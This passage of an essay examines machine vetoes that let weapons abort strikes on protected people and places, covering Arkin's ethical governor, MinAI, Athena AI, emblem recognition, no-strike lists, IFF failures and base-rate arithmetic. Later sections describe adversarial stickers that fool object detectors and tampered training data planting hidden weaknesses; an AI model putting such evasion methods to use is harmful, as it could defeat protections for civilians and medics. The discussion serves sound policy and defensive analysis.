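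The biggest change would come from the governor's rule on uncertainty, which forbids firing unless the machine itself is sure enough of what the target is. Applied to human orders, this rule would be a very demanding veto. It might have saved the children in Kunar whom soldiers took for armed men, since the software would have had to classify them as combatants before allowing the attack. In principle it could apply to many other misidentifications. But it would also block attacks on real enemy soldiers whom the sensor could not see clearly through smoke, darkness or cover. The simulation assumed good identification, so it does not show how often this would happen.

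Arkin later adapted the governor to monitor people. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that follows the interaction between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. The disease often takes away control of the face, so the caregiver can miss what the patient feels. The software looks for cues such as raised voices, and a robot then speaks or gestures. The robot can advise the patient and caregiver but cannot stop them from doing anything, although this setting is much gentler than a decision to fire.

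### MinAI and the unexpected object

Galliott and Scholz designed MinAI from the start to check human orders. Its prohibitions cover protected symbols and locations, signs of surrender (including radio beacons), and people who are out of the fight (hors de combat), for example because they are wounded. Engineers would hard-code these prohibitions into the weapon, whereas Arkin's governor loads its rules from a database and interprets them for each situation. If MinAI detects something protected that the planners did not expect, it abandons the target and follows a failsafe instruction, such as steering toward empty ground. It also keeps a log for later review.

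MinAI treats uncertainty in the opposite way to the governor. It stops a strike only if there is a positive reason to, so if the picture is too blurred to recognise anything, the bomb continues to the target. This should produce fewer false vetoes but more missed ones.

How much the veto can catch depends on the condition that the object must be unexpected. A weapon can identify an unexpected object only if it has data on what the planners expected. Galliott and Scholz place the decision about what is expected in the targeting process, outside the weapon. Their model is conceptual and does not specify what data the planners would give the weapon. The simplest arrangement would be a list of the protected objects that the planners had considered for this attack. The weapon would compare the list with what it detected in the blast area, and abort if it found any protected object that was not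 on it.

Every entry on such a list turns off the veto for one object, so the planners have to settle the difficult questions themselves. They decide whether a clinic near the target is far enough away, whether it has lost its protection because the enemy is using it, and whether the expected harm is proportionate. They also decide what to do about a red cross they believe is false, which is Galliott and Scholz's answer to part of the worry about deception. A planner who knew about a cemetery could add it to the list, and the system would then not block a strike on soldiers firing from it.

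Mistakes in the list of expected objects could be fatal. The hospital in Kunduz was on the no-strike list, so in one sense the US military expected it to be there, though the crew did not. If engineers entered the whole no-strike list into the weapon as "expected", the bomb would ignore the sites it should avoid. The list of expected objects must contain only those that someone has considered in planning this particular attack.

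Even a careful list can allow a mistaken strike. Suppose the planners know that a clinic stands beside an enemy headquarters, and they add the clinic to the list. If the pilot then confuses the two buildings and aims at the clinic, the weapon will hit the clinic because it has instructions to disregard it. To prevent this, the planners would have to record that the clinic may be near the explosion but must not be the aim point, and the weapon would have to measure positions accurately enough to tell the difference.

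In dynamic targeting, planners would have little time to list protected objects, so almost all of them would be unexpected. The veto would be strictest when there had been the least planning. This is probably an advantage, because many attacks on hospitals happen in hurried operations. But it would also stop a crew that knew about a clinic and had good reason to think the attack lawful, if they had no time to list the clinic.

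No weapon in the 2018 article worked this way. Devitt and colleagues later reported trials in which two Australian companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, used image recognition to detect signs of surrender. They also showed how software could combine detections using simple rules, such as concluding that a red cross is on a tent if it appears inside the tent's outline. The trials tested recognition, but a bomb that abandons its target on that basis remained untested.

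### The case for a narrow check

Galliott and Scholz compare MinAI with maximally-just AI (MaxAI), a machine that reasons about everything ethics permits or requires, including when it ought to attack. They regard Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of MaxAI.

They argue, in part, that a machine interpreting many rules has to resolve conflicts between them, and that each interpretation could introduce a fatal mistake that no human made. They think building such a machine might do good, but that nobody has a duty to build it. A few fixed prohibitions need much less interpretation. These prohibitions also stay closer to human moral judgement, because people settled their content in advance and the machine only applies it.

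The funeral scenario supports them. Someone had to decide that a cemetery is a cultural landmark and how close counts as "near", and the governor applied those choices to a situation they fit poorly. MinAI would need similar definitions for its protected sites, but far fewer, and planners could correct any that fit a particular attack poorly.

They also point out that a weapon may lose contact with its base and have to decide with its onboard computer, which may not be powerful if the weapon is cheap and disposable. They warn that people who depend on a machine for hard moral decisions may lose the skill to make them. And they object that armies would be waiting for general AI that may never arrive while weapons kept hitting hospitals. Their examples of AI failure include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to write racist and sexual messages from its users. Machines have become much better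 at reasoning since 2018, so some of these points are dated.

The objection that neural networks cannot account for their own reasoning also applies to MinAI, which would probably need a neural network to recognise a red cross. The rule applied after recognition is hard-coded. An engineer can inspect "if a red cross is present and unexpected, abort" in a minute, but can't inspect the part that decides whether a red cross is present in the same way. The argument from error is stronger, because a narrow check can go wrong in fewer places and its mistakes are easier to find.

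MinAI does not protect anything that its short list leaves out. This includes the passenger train on the railway bridge, one of Galliott and Scholz's own examples, because a train carries no protected symbol and is not surrendering. MinAI would need another rule to protect the train, and each such rule would make it a little more like the governor.

### Athena AI

Stephen Bornstein, an engineer and Australian army reserve officer, founded Cyborg Dynamics, one of the companies in the surrender trials. Athena AI belonged to the same group. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) write that the project used the idea of minimally-just AI from its start in 2018. Scholz also co-wrote the paper, so the account comes from people who helped create the system.

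Athena analyses images and marks non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. It then alerts the operator that a person or object must not be attacked. The screen also shows the software's confidence level and the probability of blast damage. Roberson and colleagues give the example of a vehicle driving through a town, where the harm a strike would cause to nearby people and buildings changes constantly and an operator has trouble keeping track of it.

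Athena applies MinAI's prohibitions but, unlike MinAI, cannot disobey an order. It advises the operator, who still decides, because its designers wanted humans to bear the legal and ethical responsibility. They also planned training on when to trust the software and when to check it against other information.

To write the rules, the team began with scenarios from a former military legal officer that required difficult decisions based on little intelligence. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers then worked out how software might apply the law of war to such cases. This produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months to account for changes in the law and the performance of the neural networks. The engineers can trace each network to the data they trained it on, and they test it on footage that was not in that data.

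In 2022 much of the testing with human operators was still to come. An Athena AI fact sheet (2023) lists the Australian Army among its customers and mentions independent reviews by Deakin University and by human-factors specialists at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the defence department's research arm. Bornstein later described one test in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*. Soldiers who direct aircraft onto targets used Athena in a dynamic-targeting exercise where civilians and protected persons kept changing roles. He said the soldiers' decisions became faster and more lawful.

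That would be important evidence, but he gave no figures. Readers would need the number of wrong attacks and wrong refusals, with and without Athena, to tell whether soldiers noticed more protected people or fired less. The magazine calls the software "battle-tested", but the use it describes took place in an exercise.

Engineers have also put Athena on armed machines. *Cyborg Dynamics Warfighter UGV development breaks cover* (Wong) reports on a prototype ground robot that carries it to reduce the strain on the operator. A presentation by Skyborne describes work to add it to the Cerberus, a 10-kilogram drone that fires 40-millimetre rounds. The stated aim is to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing, so recognition software that can slow down an attack on a hospital can also speed up an attack on a truck.

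SightLine Applications, a US maker of video-processing software, bought Athena AI in March 2025, and Bornstein became the combined firm's chief product officer (Unmanned Systems Technology, *SightLine Acquires AI-Enabled Computer Vision Specialist*, 2025). In August the company renamed itself Sightline Intelligence and released Aided Target Recognition, which detects and tracks objects from aboard a drone. The software is intended for the US Army and US special operations forces, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Sightline Intelligence Launches with Software for SOCOM* (2025). In June 2026 the company announced tools that let customers add new classes of target, which Bornstein said would support "more autonomous mission workflows" (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Sightline Intelligence Unveils Adaptive Edge AI Tools*, 2026).

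The marketing has moved from finding what soldiers may not attack towards finding targets, though this doesn't prove that the company removed the protective functions. In the 2025 interview, Bornstein said Athena makes a "wave-off" possible if a civilian enters the area a strike would affect, and that humans must still authorise attacks. His answer doesn't make clear whether the software waves off the weapon by itself, which would be a machine veto, or only tells the operator to do so, which would be the same advice as before.

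Other systems close to being used also only give advice. Target Workbench, a program from the US software company Palantir, can flag civilians for the people planning a strike, who confirm or reject each detection before it enters the check for civilian harm. A company engineer said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the AI informs decisions without making them. Australia has been even more cautious with Palantir's Maven targeting system. Its defence department is trying out the system on an isolated network with the AI functions turned off, according to iTnews' *Defence says Palantir is "sandboxed" in its environment*.

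### Coding proportionality

The three designs differ most in how they handle proportionality. Arkin's governor computes it, Athena shows the operator relevant information, and MinAI leaves it out.

The two parts of Arkin's method are easy to confuse. One part searches for the weapon and release point that cause the least harm, which corresponds to the duty of precaution. A computer can do this well if its damage estimates are good, since it only has to compare ways of hitting the same target. The other part is a table that relates acceptable harm to military necessity. This is the proportionality judgement, and it is much harder to defend because it turns the legal question of whether harm is excessive into a rating that somebody chose before the attack.

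Defenders can reply that armies already use numbers to limit civilian harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models behave when they choose targets, uses a measure from US military practice, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, as a threshold for acceptable harm. If a commander can set such a limit, a machine can enforce it without the anger or tiredness that might lead a person to raise it. The commander still exercises human judgement in setting the number.

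A target's rating can become outdated within hours. Destroying a convoy matters far more if it is about to overrun a village than if it is retreating, but the governor would keep using the old rating until someone changed it. The governor also adds damaged buildings and deaths into a single total, so a programmer has to decide how many damaged buildings equal one death. Dennis and Fisher doubt that a function can easily capture a concept as broad as human well-being. The prototype's table permits any level of collateral damage at the highest rating, so the proportionality check places no limit on strikes against the targets commanders most want to hit.

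MinAI avoids this by leaving the judgement of proportionality to the planners. This works as long as their information is still correct when the weapon arrives. In many of CNA's cases it was not, so the planners had based their judgement on the wrong facts.

Extending the "unexpected" condition could help with that. Planners could enter the number of people they expected near the target, and the weapon would abort if it counted many more. It would check only whether the assumption behind the human judgement still held, without weighing lives against military advantage itself. Counting people from the air is difficult, and nobody can count those inside a building, but this check seems a more promising use of a machine than Arkin's table.

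### Cases that no program can decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) raise another objection, based on mathematics, in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They argue that a computer must sometimes fail to recognise the right action even when it has all the information it needs.

In one thought experiment, an engineer known to be a villain writes the control software for a railway switch and hands over its code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a runaway trolley towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. The code always determines which choice is right, but no algorithm can find the right choice for every possible program.

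Englert and colleagues prove that no program can check every piece of switch software, by showing that such a program would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. To see why no program can solve the halting problem, suppose that program A always answered it correctly. We could then write a program B that takes the code of any program and uses A to find out whether that program stops when given its own code as input. B runs forever if A answers yes and stops if A answers no. When B is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of A's answer. This contradicts the assumption that A is always correct, so A cannot exist.

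The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on a machine veto. The robot in the example has to predict what an arbitrary program will do on every possible input. In the military version, drones land on self-driving vehicles, inspect the software and must use deadly force if it is malicious. A check for a red cross only runs a fixed calculation on a picture and returns an answer after a limited number of steps. The answer may be wrong, but not because of the halting problem. The proof doesn't apply to Arkin's governor either, since it tests a finite set of rules and tries a finite number of weapons and release points.

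Englert and colleagues concede that the undecidable cases might be rare and contrived. They also make no claim about whether a human could do better, so their proof is no reason to prefer a human's decision to a machine's. Their recommendation that manufacturers write an exact specification for such software is more relevant, as is their advice to supply a computer-checkable proof that the program meets it. Both are much easier for a few fixed prohibitions than for a full moral reasoner. However, such a proof would cover only what the weapon does after it recognises a hospital, not whether it recognises one.

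One objection to rule-based systems is that nobody can write a rule for every situation in a war. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* accepts that this limits Arkin's approach and proposes also using machines that learn moral habits from examples. Arkin objects that such a machine could not explain its choices and that its operator could not reliably predict them. The article replies that people are unpredictable too and often invent their reasons afterwards. That comparison may be fair for a robot that replaces a soldier, but it is less convincing for a veto, because a commander making plans needs to know which attacks the veto will stop.

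MinAI does not need a rule for every situation, because the human decision stands where no rule applies. Whether that is safe depends on how good the decision was. In a case nobody foresaw, Arkin's governor will usually hold fire because no obligation to fire applies, whereas MinAI will let the bomb continue. As Dakota Digital Academy points out, another military could take Arkin's design and make firing the default.

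## How a weapon could recognise what it must not hit

For a machine veto to work, the weapon has to recognise that its target is protected. It could do this with its own camera or other sensors, by comparing the target's position with a database such as the no-strike list, or by picking up a signal that the protected people transmit. Many weapons can't use all of these methods. The basic Excalibur artillery shell steers to its coordinates by satellite navigation and has no camera, so it could not detect a red cross on a roof, though a list of forbidden coordinates might still stop it.

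### Why a camera can miss a red cross

The states that adopted the red cross in 1864 expected soldiers to recognise it by eye. A camera on a fast-moving weapon may not capture enough detail to do the same. Suppose its image is 640 pixels wide and covers a 10-degree field of view. From 3 kilometres away, each pixel covers about 80 centimetres, so a flag 2 metres wide is only two or three pixels across, too few to show the cross. A 10-metre flag would be about 12 pixels across, which might be enough.

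Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues estimate in *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024) that such symbols can be recognised from roughly 100 metres away. A bomb falling at 250 metres per second covers that distance in 0.4 seconds, which is too little time to steer elsewhere. A better lens or a bigger emblem would increase the range, but the estimate suggests that this kind of check is more promising for a slow drone than for a bomb.

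Many military cameras are thermal cameras, which record the infrared radiation that objects give off as heat instead of their colour. A red cross painted on a white background on a roof is at the same temperature as the white paint, so it blends in. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) described a remedy that the ICRC had tested, an adhesive tape that strongly reflects heat radiation. When the tape faces upwards, it mostly reflects the sky, which is usually much colder than a roof, so a cross made of it stands out.

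In one test, an aircraft with an infrared camera flew over four rooftop flags between 2 and 10 metres wide. Loye called the results very encouraging by day and at night, but they depended heavily on the size of the flag, and dew made the crosses fainter. In a test at sea, in rain and thick cloud, the camera could hardly identify the crosses on a lifeboat, which covered only 1.3 square metres.

The law already encourages such measures. An annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting the red part of the emblem over black primer to help infrared instruments identify it. Black paint absorbs near-infrared light, so the primer probably helps night-vision devices that use reflected light more than it helps thermal cameras.

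Ambulances are also hard to recognise because armies often build them on the same body as combat vehicles. Hinck and colleagues show two British armoured vehicles, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics, that differ mainly in a few small emblems. They also describe the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own targets using infrared and radar-type sensors. It attacks when an object matches two of three criteria: shape, material and temperature. An armoured ambulance could easily match all three.

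Some medical sites have no visible emblem, so a weapon that relied on emblems would treat them like any other building. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that displaying the emblem is optional and that the law protects a hospital with or without it. In some recent conflicts, armed forces and medical organisations have left their facilities unmarked. According to *The Geneva Emblem and Camouflage of Medical Facilities*, an appendix to a US Army manual, a commander may order medics to camouflage a facility and its emblem if leaving the facility visible would endanger an operation.

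### What tests of detection have measured

Nobody appears to have published how often a weapon in flight recognises a red cross, an ambulance, a child or a surrendering soldier. Devitt and colleagues' example images show that recognition is possible, but not how often it fails.

The closest public measurements come from drone search and rescue. *AegisBench* (2026) tested person detectors on aerial images degraded to imitate disaster conditions. In low light, three detectors of different designs found none of the people in either of two image collections. The result held when the researchers retrained the detectors and when they used a measure that did not depend on a confidence threshold. Training on similarly degraded images helped only partly.

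The detectors also gave no obvious sign that they were failing. Across the tests, most of the detections they still made were correct, so an operator would see accurate boxes around some people and have no reason to suspect that the detector had missed others. This is dangerous for a veto, because the operator sees no warning whether the area is empty or the detector has missed the people in it.

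Search-and-rescue images are an imperfect guide to war, where a drone would often use a thermal camera at night. A thermal camera could show people that an ordinary camera misses, but it cannot show a painted cross. A weapon would probably need both cameras and software to combine their images.

People may still be better than machines at some of this recognition. *Psych-Occlusion* (2024) cites research in which humans outperformed computer vision at spotting people from the air during searches, and notes that human vision copes well when a person is partly hidden. Vision software has improved since that research, so the comparison may be out of date. The searchers were also looking for someone to rescue, and a gunner looking for an enemy may not notice a civilian who would be obvious to a rescuer.

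### Status that depends on conduct

Recognising a person is only the first step, because whether the law protects them depends largely on what they are doing or their condition. A soldier too badly wounded to fight is protected, while one lying in the same position behind a rifle is not.

Hinck and colleagues propose to separate such cases with pose estimation, in which software locates a person's joints in an image and infers their posture. They would train it on categories such as fighting, lurking and injured, using footage from real wars, video games and films. They illustrate the idea with drone images of wounded soldiers, stretcher-bearers and men waiting in ambush. From above, a man in ambush and a wounded man can look very similar. Hinck and colleagues accept that written rules would cover only part of the problem and that the software would need context, such as the course of the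 battle. A missile has little computing power for such analysis.

Surrender has the advantage of being an action. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could look for a sequence in which someone holds a gun, drops it and raises their hands. This is better evidence than a single image of raised hands, but the weapon's sensor must keep the person in view throughout. A circling drone could do this, but a bomb that has the person in view only for its last second could not. Neither sensor would help someone too badly hurt to raise their arms.

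An operator can also send a drone for a second look. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imaginary case in which an AI assistant detects movement around an enemy armoured vehicle and recommends sending a small drone. The drone finds wounded soldiers there, and the assistant tells the operator. The case is a useful design idea, but it includes no evidence that existing software could recognise that the soldiers were wounded.

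Hinck and colleagues go further and suggest that machines should learn to recognise combatants and treat everyone else as protected. This follows the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. If a machine applied this approach to a human order, it would work much like Arkin's certainty rule. It could save people mistaken for fighters but would also block many lawful attacks.

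### No-strike lists

A database can protect a building that no sensor would recognise as special. Software can check it almost instantly, but the result is only as accurate as the entry. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a Yugoslav arms agency, killing three people. The embassy had moved in 1996, but George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to validate targets had its correct location. Software that compared the bombs' coordinates with those databases would also have approved the strike.

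Aid organisations supply much of the information about their work. In Syria, from 2014, they emailed forms with their locations to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, which forwarded the details to the warring parties without verifying them. One wrong digit in the second decimal place of a latitude shifts a hospital's recorded position by a kilometre or more. A new clinic in a tent may not be in the database, and an ambulance will have left its recorded position by the time anyone reads it.

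Even a correct entry needs a boundary. If the list records a large hospital as a single point and the software blocks strikes within 50 metres, a bomb aimed at a wing 80 metres from that point will pass the check. A wider boundary would protect the wing, but it would also block lawful attacks on buildings across the street. Recording each site's outline would work better, provided somebody updates it when the site expands.

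In dynamic targeting, the list may go unused even if it is accurate. Devitt and colleagues observe that consulting it is part of a planning process that may not suit short-notice operations. When troops under fire ask for help, a crew already in the air may receive only a verbal description of a building, which they cannot look up in the list.

Software that automatically compares the target with the list could catch a match that staff overlook, as they did in Kunduz, provided it has a recent copy of the list and the coordinates of the place the weapon will actually hit. A copy loaded at takeoff would not include a clinic that opened later that afternoon. The software would also have to repeat the check whenever the crew changed its aim.

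A secure, direct link between aid organisations and military surveillance systems could reduce some errors in the data. A hospital would send its location, and military software would compare it with satellite images and other intelligence, then tell the hospital whether it had accepted the entry. This could catch a mistyped coordinate within minutes, and the military could not later deny having received the warning. But aid organisations depend on being seen as neutral, and many would be reluctant to feed data into a system that also finds targets. Militaries would worry about hackers and false reports entering through the link.

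### Identification friend or foe

Armed forces have long used a signal that means "do not shoot" to protect their own aircraft. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a radar or fighter sends a coded radio query, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies with a code. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as a friend, but an aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

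On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone in northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots had queried the helicopters in two identification friend or foe (IFF) modes. In one mode, the helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, because nobody had told their crews to change it when they entered. In the other, which was encrypted, the lead pilot briefly received a friendly reply and then nothing.

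The F-15 pilots flew closer to look and mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Iraqi Hinds. A radar aircraft was supposed to control traffic in the zone, and its crew had information about the helicopters but did not warn the pilots. Air Force investigators described both errors as part of a chain of failures that also included the Army helicopters' poor integration into the wider operation. They could not establish why the encrypted mode had failed.

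In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly jets. One was the US Navy aircraft that a battery had classified as a ballistic missile. The other, shot down ten days earlier, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both its crew died. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet's transponder had probably lost power, and the battery did not have the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified it. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace, and its crew had about a minute to decide.

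A US advisory panel, the Defense Science Board's task force on the Patriot, reported in 2005 that IFF had performed very poorly and that training exercises before the war had shown the same weakness.

In all three shootdowns the "do not shoot" cue was missing or did not get through, and the people firing had other information that seemed to indicate an enemy. IFF still prevents attacks on friendly aircraft when it works, and three famous failures do not show how often it works. But these aircraft belonged to allied forces that had shared codes and strong reasons to make the system work. A surgical team in a besieged town would find it much harder to keep a transmitter running with the right settings.

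If most hospitals transmitted a protective signal, those without one could be in more danger, because officers might start to assume that a building with no signal was not a hospital. The law protects hospitals whether or not they transmit. A veto should therefore treat a signal as a reason to stop, but never treat the lack of one as a reason to fire.

IFF also has the advantage that its codes are secret from the enemy, whereas a hospital's signal has to be readable by the force that might attack it. Digital signatures solve part of this problem, since anyone can verify a signature that only the holder of a private key can produce.

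### Whiteflag

Whiteflag is a free, open standard for sending messages about protected people and places in a conflict. Devitt and colleagues, who include one of its developers, describe messages that mark a protected site, report an emergency or give a status update. A hospital, car transponder or radio beacon could send them, and a military map or a guided weapon could receive them. The messages go onto a blockchain, a shared record with copies on many computers, so no single party can delete or alter them.

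The blockchain proves who sent a message and when, but not that it is true. To judge whether messages are true, Devitt and colleagues propose giving less weight to sources that have been wrong before, and grouping similar sources so that a hundred reports from the same organisation do not count as a hundred independent sources. If communications fail, the separate copies of the record can be reconciled afterwards. That would help an investigator, but it would come too late to affect a bomb that fell while the network was down.

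One proposed use is surrender by beacon or text message, which could help soldiers the enemy cannot see. Devitt and colleagues think it might have saved Iraqi soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War. The weapon would still have to connect the message with the right group of people, and one soldier cannot surrender by phone for a whole trench. By 2018 Whiteflag had reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which meant it worked in trials but still needed operational testing.

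### A radio emblem for weapons

Medical ships and aircraft already use light and radio signals to identify themselves. The rules recorded by the UK Parliament (1995) reserve these signals for medical units and transports, although other vehicles may use flashing blue lights unless the parties agree otherwise.

Hinck and colleagues, most of whom work at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, want a new emblem that weapons can detect automatically. In their design, a hospital constantly transmits a radar signal containing its position and a code. An approaching weapon checks both against a database. It then sends a radio query to a tag at the hospital and aborts the attack if the tag replies.

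Requiring all these steps makes a false signal less likely to stop an attack, but any one step can fail and leave the hospital unprotected. If each of the three worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the weapon would complete the sequence only about 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Hinck and colleagues recognise that a signal may be missing and suggest that a human could decide unclear cases. But they estimate that the signals might arrive at most 30 seconds before the missile, which leaves little time to consult anyone.

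The database step does not work for anything that moves. For people on foot, Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag in every weapon, so that anyone without a tag counts as protected. They acknowledge that every arms maker and army would have to cooperate, and that all existing rifles would have to be replaced or modified. This makes the proposal far less realistic than a hospital's transmitter. It would also protect any fighter with an untagged gun.

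### The Red Cross's digital emblem

The ICRC's digital emblem marks servers, data and networks as medical or humanitarian so that hackers working for a party to a conflict can recognise them. It does not give a missile the location of a hospital.

The project began in 2020. The ICRC chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem after almost four years of consultations, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, report that a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical internet standards, started work on it in July 2025. In July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype built with the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Several national Red Cross societies had already tried it, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*.

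The emblem still has no legal force. The prototype needs more testing and a finished standard, and Swissinfo's *Nouvelle étape au CICR vers un emblème humanitaire numérique* reports that it was still undecided who would certify a humanitarian organisation. States would then have to write the emblem into the law of war. The ICRC was still building support in November 2026, when it presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China (ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026)).

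Some of the design work could also be useful for weapons. D'Cunha and Vignati explain that someone must be able to check the emblem without alerting its owner, just as a soldier can look at a painted cross without the hospital knowing. In the design by Hinck and colleagues, however, the weapon sends a query that reveals its approach. They see the warning as a chance to evacuate the building, but few armies would accept a weapon that gives away its approach, particularly if a nearby air-defence crew could pick up the query.

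### Telling an attacker where to strike

A signal that helps armies avoid a hospital also helps attackers find it. *Red Cross eyes digital emblem for cyberspace protection*, a news report on the ICRC's 2022 study, mentions fears that the digital emblem would identify "soft targets" for malicious actors. The objection is stronger when the signal reveals a physical location. Hinck and colleagues cite the hospitals in Kunduz and in Al-Atareb, Syria, which were attacked even though their coordinates had been sent to the parties.

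A signal adds little danger for a large city hospital, which anyone can find on a map, but much more for a clinic hidden in a basement or an ambulance on a back road. Whiteflag lets the sender encrypt a message so that only chosen recipients can read it, but the clinic would still have to reveal itself to the force most likely to bomb it, because that force needs the warning.

People on the ground therefore need to be able to choose whether to transmit. D'Cunha and Vignati argue that the authority responsible for each user should decide when and where to display the digital emblem, as it does with the painted one. This is sensible, but a veto based on signals would then be weakest in wars where medics trust the enemy least. The permanent record might deter some deliberate attacks, because attackers would find it harder to claim ignorance afterwards, but it would do little to deter a government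 that does not expect to face a court.

### False emblems

An army that knows enemy weapons turn away from a red cross has a stronger motive to put one on something that is not protected. Additional Protocol I forbids this. Article 37 bans perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making them believe they must respect a legal protection and then betraying that trust, as when soldiers pretend to surrender and then open fire. Painting a red cross on an ammunition truck just to keep it safe may not be perfidy, but the Protocol bans it separately as improper use of the emblem.

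Galliott and Scholz accept that some fighters will break these rules. They reply that false emblems could even help an attacker, because planners could check marked sites with the Red Cross and investigate those that don't match. If planners know a cross is false, they could also list it as expected, so that MinAI ignores it.

That could work for a fixed building that analysts have watched for days. It helps less with a truck that the planners never saw, since its cross would be unexpected and the weapon would turn away. The Red Cross also has no complete register to check. D'Cunha and Vignati point out that no central body controls the physical emblem, and armies authorise their own medical services to use it. A cross that the Red Cross doesn't know about may belong to a genuine field hospital that opened yesterday.

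Radio emblems would make some kinds of misuse easier to stop, because an authority could revoke an individual code. But misuse would be harder to prove to the public, as Hinck and colleagues note, because a journalist can photograph a false red cross but not a false radio signal.

Galliott and Scholz also consider attacks on the weapon's sensor. They argue that a target that damages the seeker in self-defence is doing something no humanitarian object would do, so the veto isn't needed. But they overlook protected sites near the target. A gun beside a clinic could damage the seeker, and the clinic would lose whatever protection the veto offered.

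### Images altered to mislead software

Small, carefully chosen changes to an object can make an image-recognition neural network misidentify it, even when a person sees only dirt or decoration. Galliott and Scholz warn that someone might disguise a real red cross so that a MinAI weapon fails to recognise it, or create a pattern that the weapon identifies as a red cross but people do not notice.

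Galliott and Scholz reply by citing experiments on traffic signs. In one, markings on stop signs made a neural network classify them as speed-limit signs. That network was a classifier, which labels an image already cropped around the object. Other researchers repeated the test with a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole scene, and it recognised the stop signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find it hard to imagine an attack that would fool a detector from every angle and distance and in every light, though they call for more research.

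Evidence against their reply had appeared a few months before their article. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues, from the first team, reported that a widely used detector missed altered stop signs in more than 85 percent of video frames in a laboratory and in well over half of the frames outdoors. They also made stickers that led a detector to report objects that were not there. These results show that using a detector is not a sufficient defence, although the tests were done at street level with ordinary cameras and do not show how well the same methods would work against a missile.

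The second danger matters more for a veto, because an army usually gains by making its own equipment look protected. It also gets around the best safeguard in MinAI's design, since planners can tell a weapon to ignore a false cross they can see, but not a pattern they haven't noticed.

Designers can make such deception harder. Hinck and colleagues propose training the recognition software against a second network that generates misleading images. Devitt and colleagues add rules for the training data, including protection from tampering and a ban on starting from networks built on unverified data, because tampered data or such a network could introduce a hidden weakness. A second type of sensor would also help, because a pattern that misleads an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal one.

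Galliott and Scholz want MinAI's code and image data to be open to everyone, so that outside researchers could find weaknesses and poorer countries could afford the system. But an enemy could study the same software, and a weapon in storage keeps its old version until somebody updates it. A possible compromise is to publish the images and test results while keeping the exact network in each weapon secret, although attacks developed against one network sometimes work on another.

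## When a veto prevents more harm than it causes

Any check will sometimes miss a hospital and sometimes detect one that isn't there. Whether a force should install the check depends on how often each error happens and how much harm it does.

### Eight cases

These are the eight combinations in the appendix by Devitt and colleagues:

| The target is | The operator believes it is | The machine takes it to be | Result |
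|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected | No attack |
| Protected | Protected | Unprotected | No attack, because the operator holds fire |
| Protected | Unprotected | Protected | The veto stops a mistaken attack |
| Protected | Unprotected | Unprotected | The attack hits something protected |
| Unprotected | Protected | Protected | No attack on a lawful target |
| Unprotected | Protected | Unprotected | No attack on a lawful target, because the operator holds fire |
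| Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected | The veto blocks a lawful attack |
| Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected | The lawful attack goes ahead |

An operator who thinks the target is protected does not order an attack, so there is nothing to veto. The machine changes the outcome only when the operator has ordered an attack and the machine classifies the target as protected.

Devitt and colleagues call a correct veto a safety net. They weigh this benefit against the military disadvantage of a false veto, such as when the software mistakes red paint on a truck for an emblem.

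Each case gets one row, but some cases are much more common than others. If most ordered strikes are lawful, the check has many more chances to block a lawful strike than to stop a mistaken one.

### A thousand strikes

Suppose a force orders N strikes, and a share p of them would hit someone or something protected by mistake. The check catches a share s of these mistaken strikes and wrongly blocks a share f of the lawful ones. Then:

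- Wrong strikes averted = N·p·s
- Lawful strikes blocked = N·(1−p)·f

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of 1,000 strikes are mistaken (p), and that the check stops 80% of mistaken strikes (s) and 5% of lawful ones (f). It would stop 16 of the 20 mistaken strikes and 49 of the 980 lawful ones. Only 16 of its 65 vetoes, or about one in four, would be right.

The check errs in a small percentage of cases, but most of its vetoes are wrong because mistaken strikes are rare. Engineers would have to reduce f to about 1.6 percent, with s unchanged, for half of the vetoes to be right.

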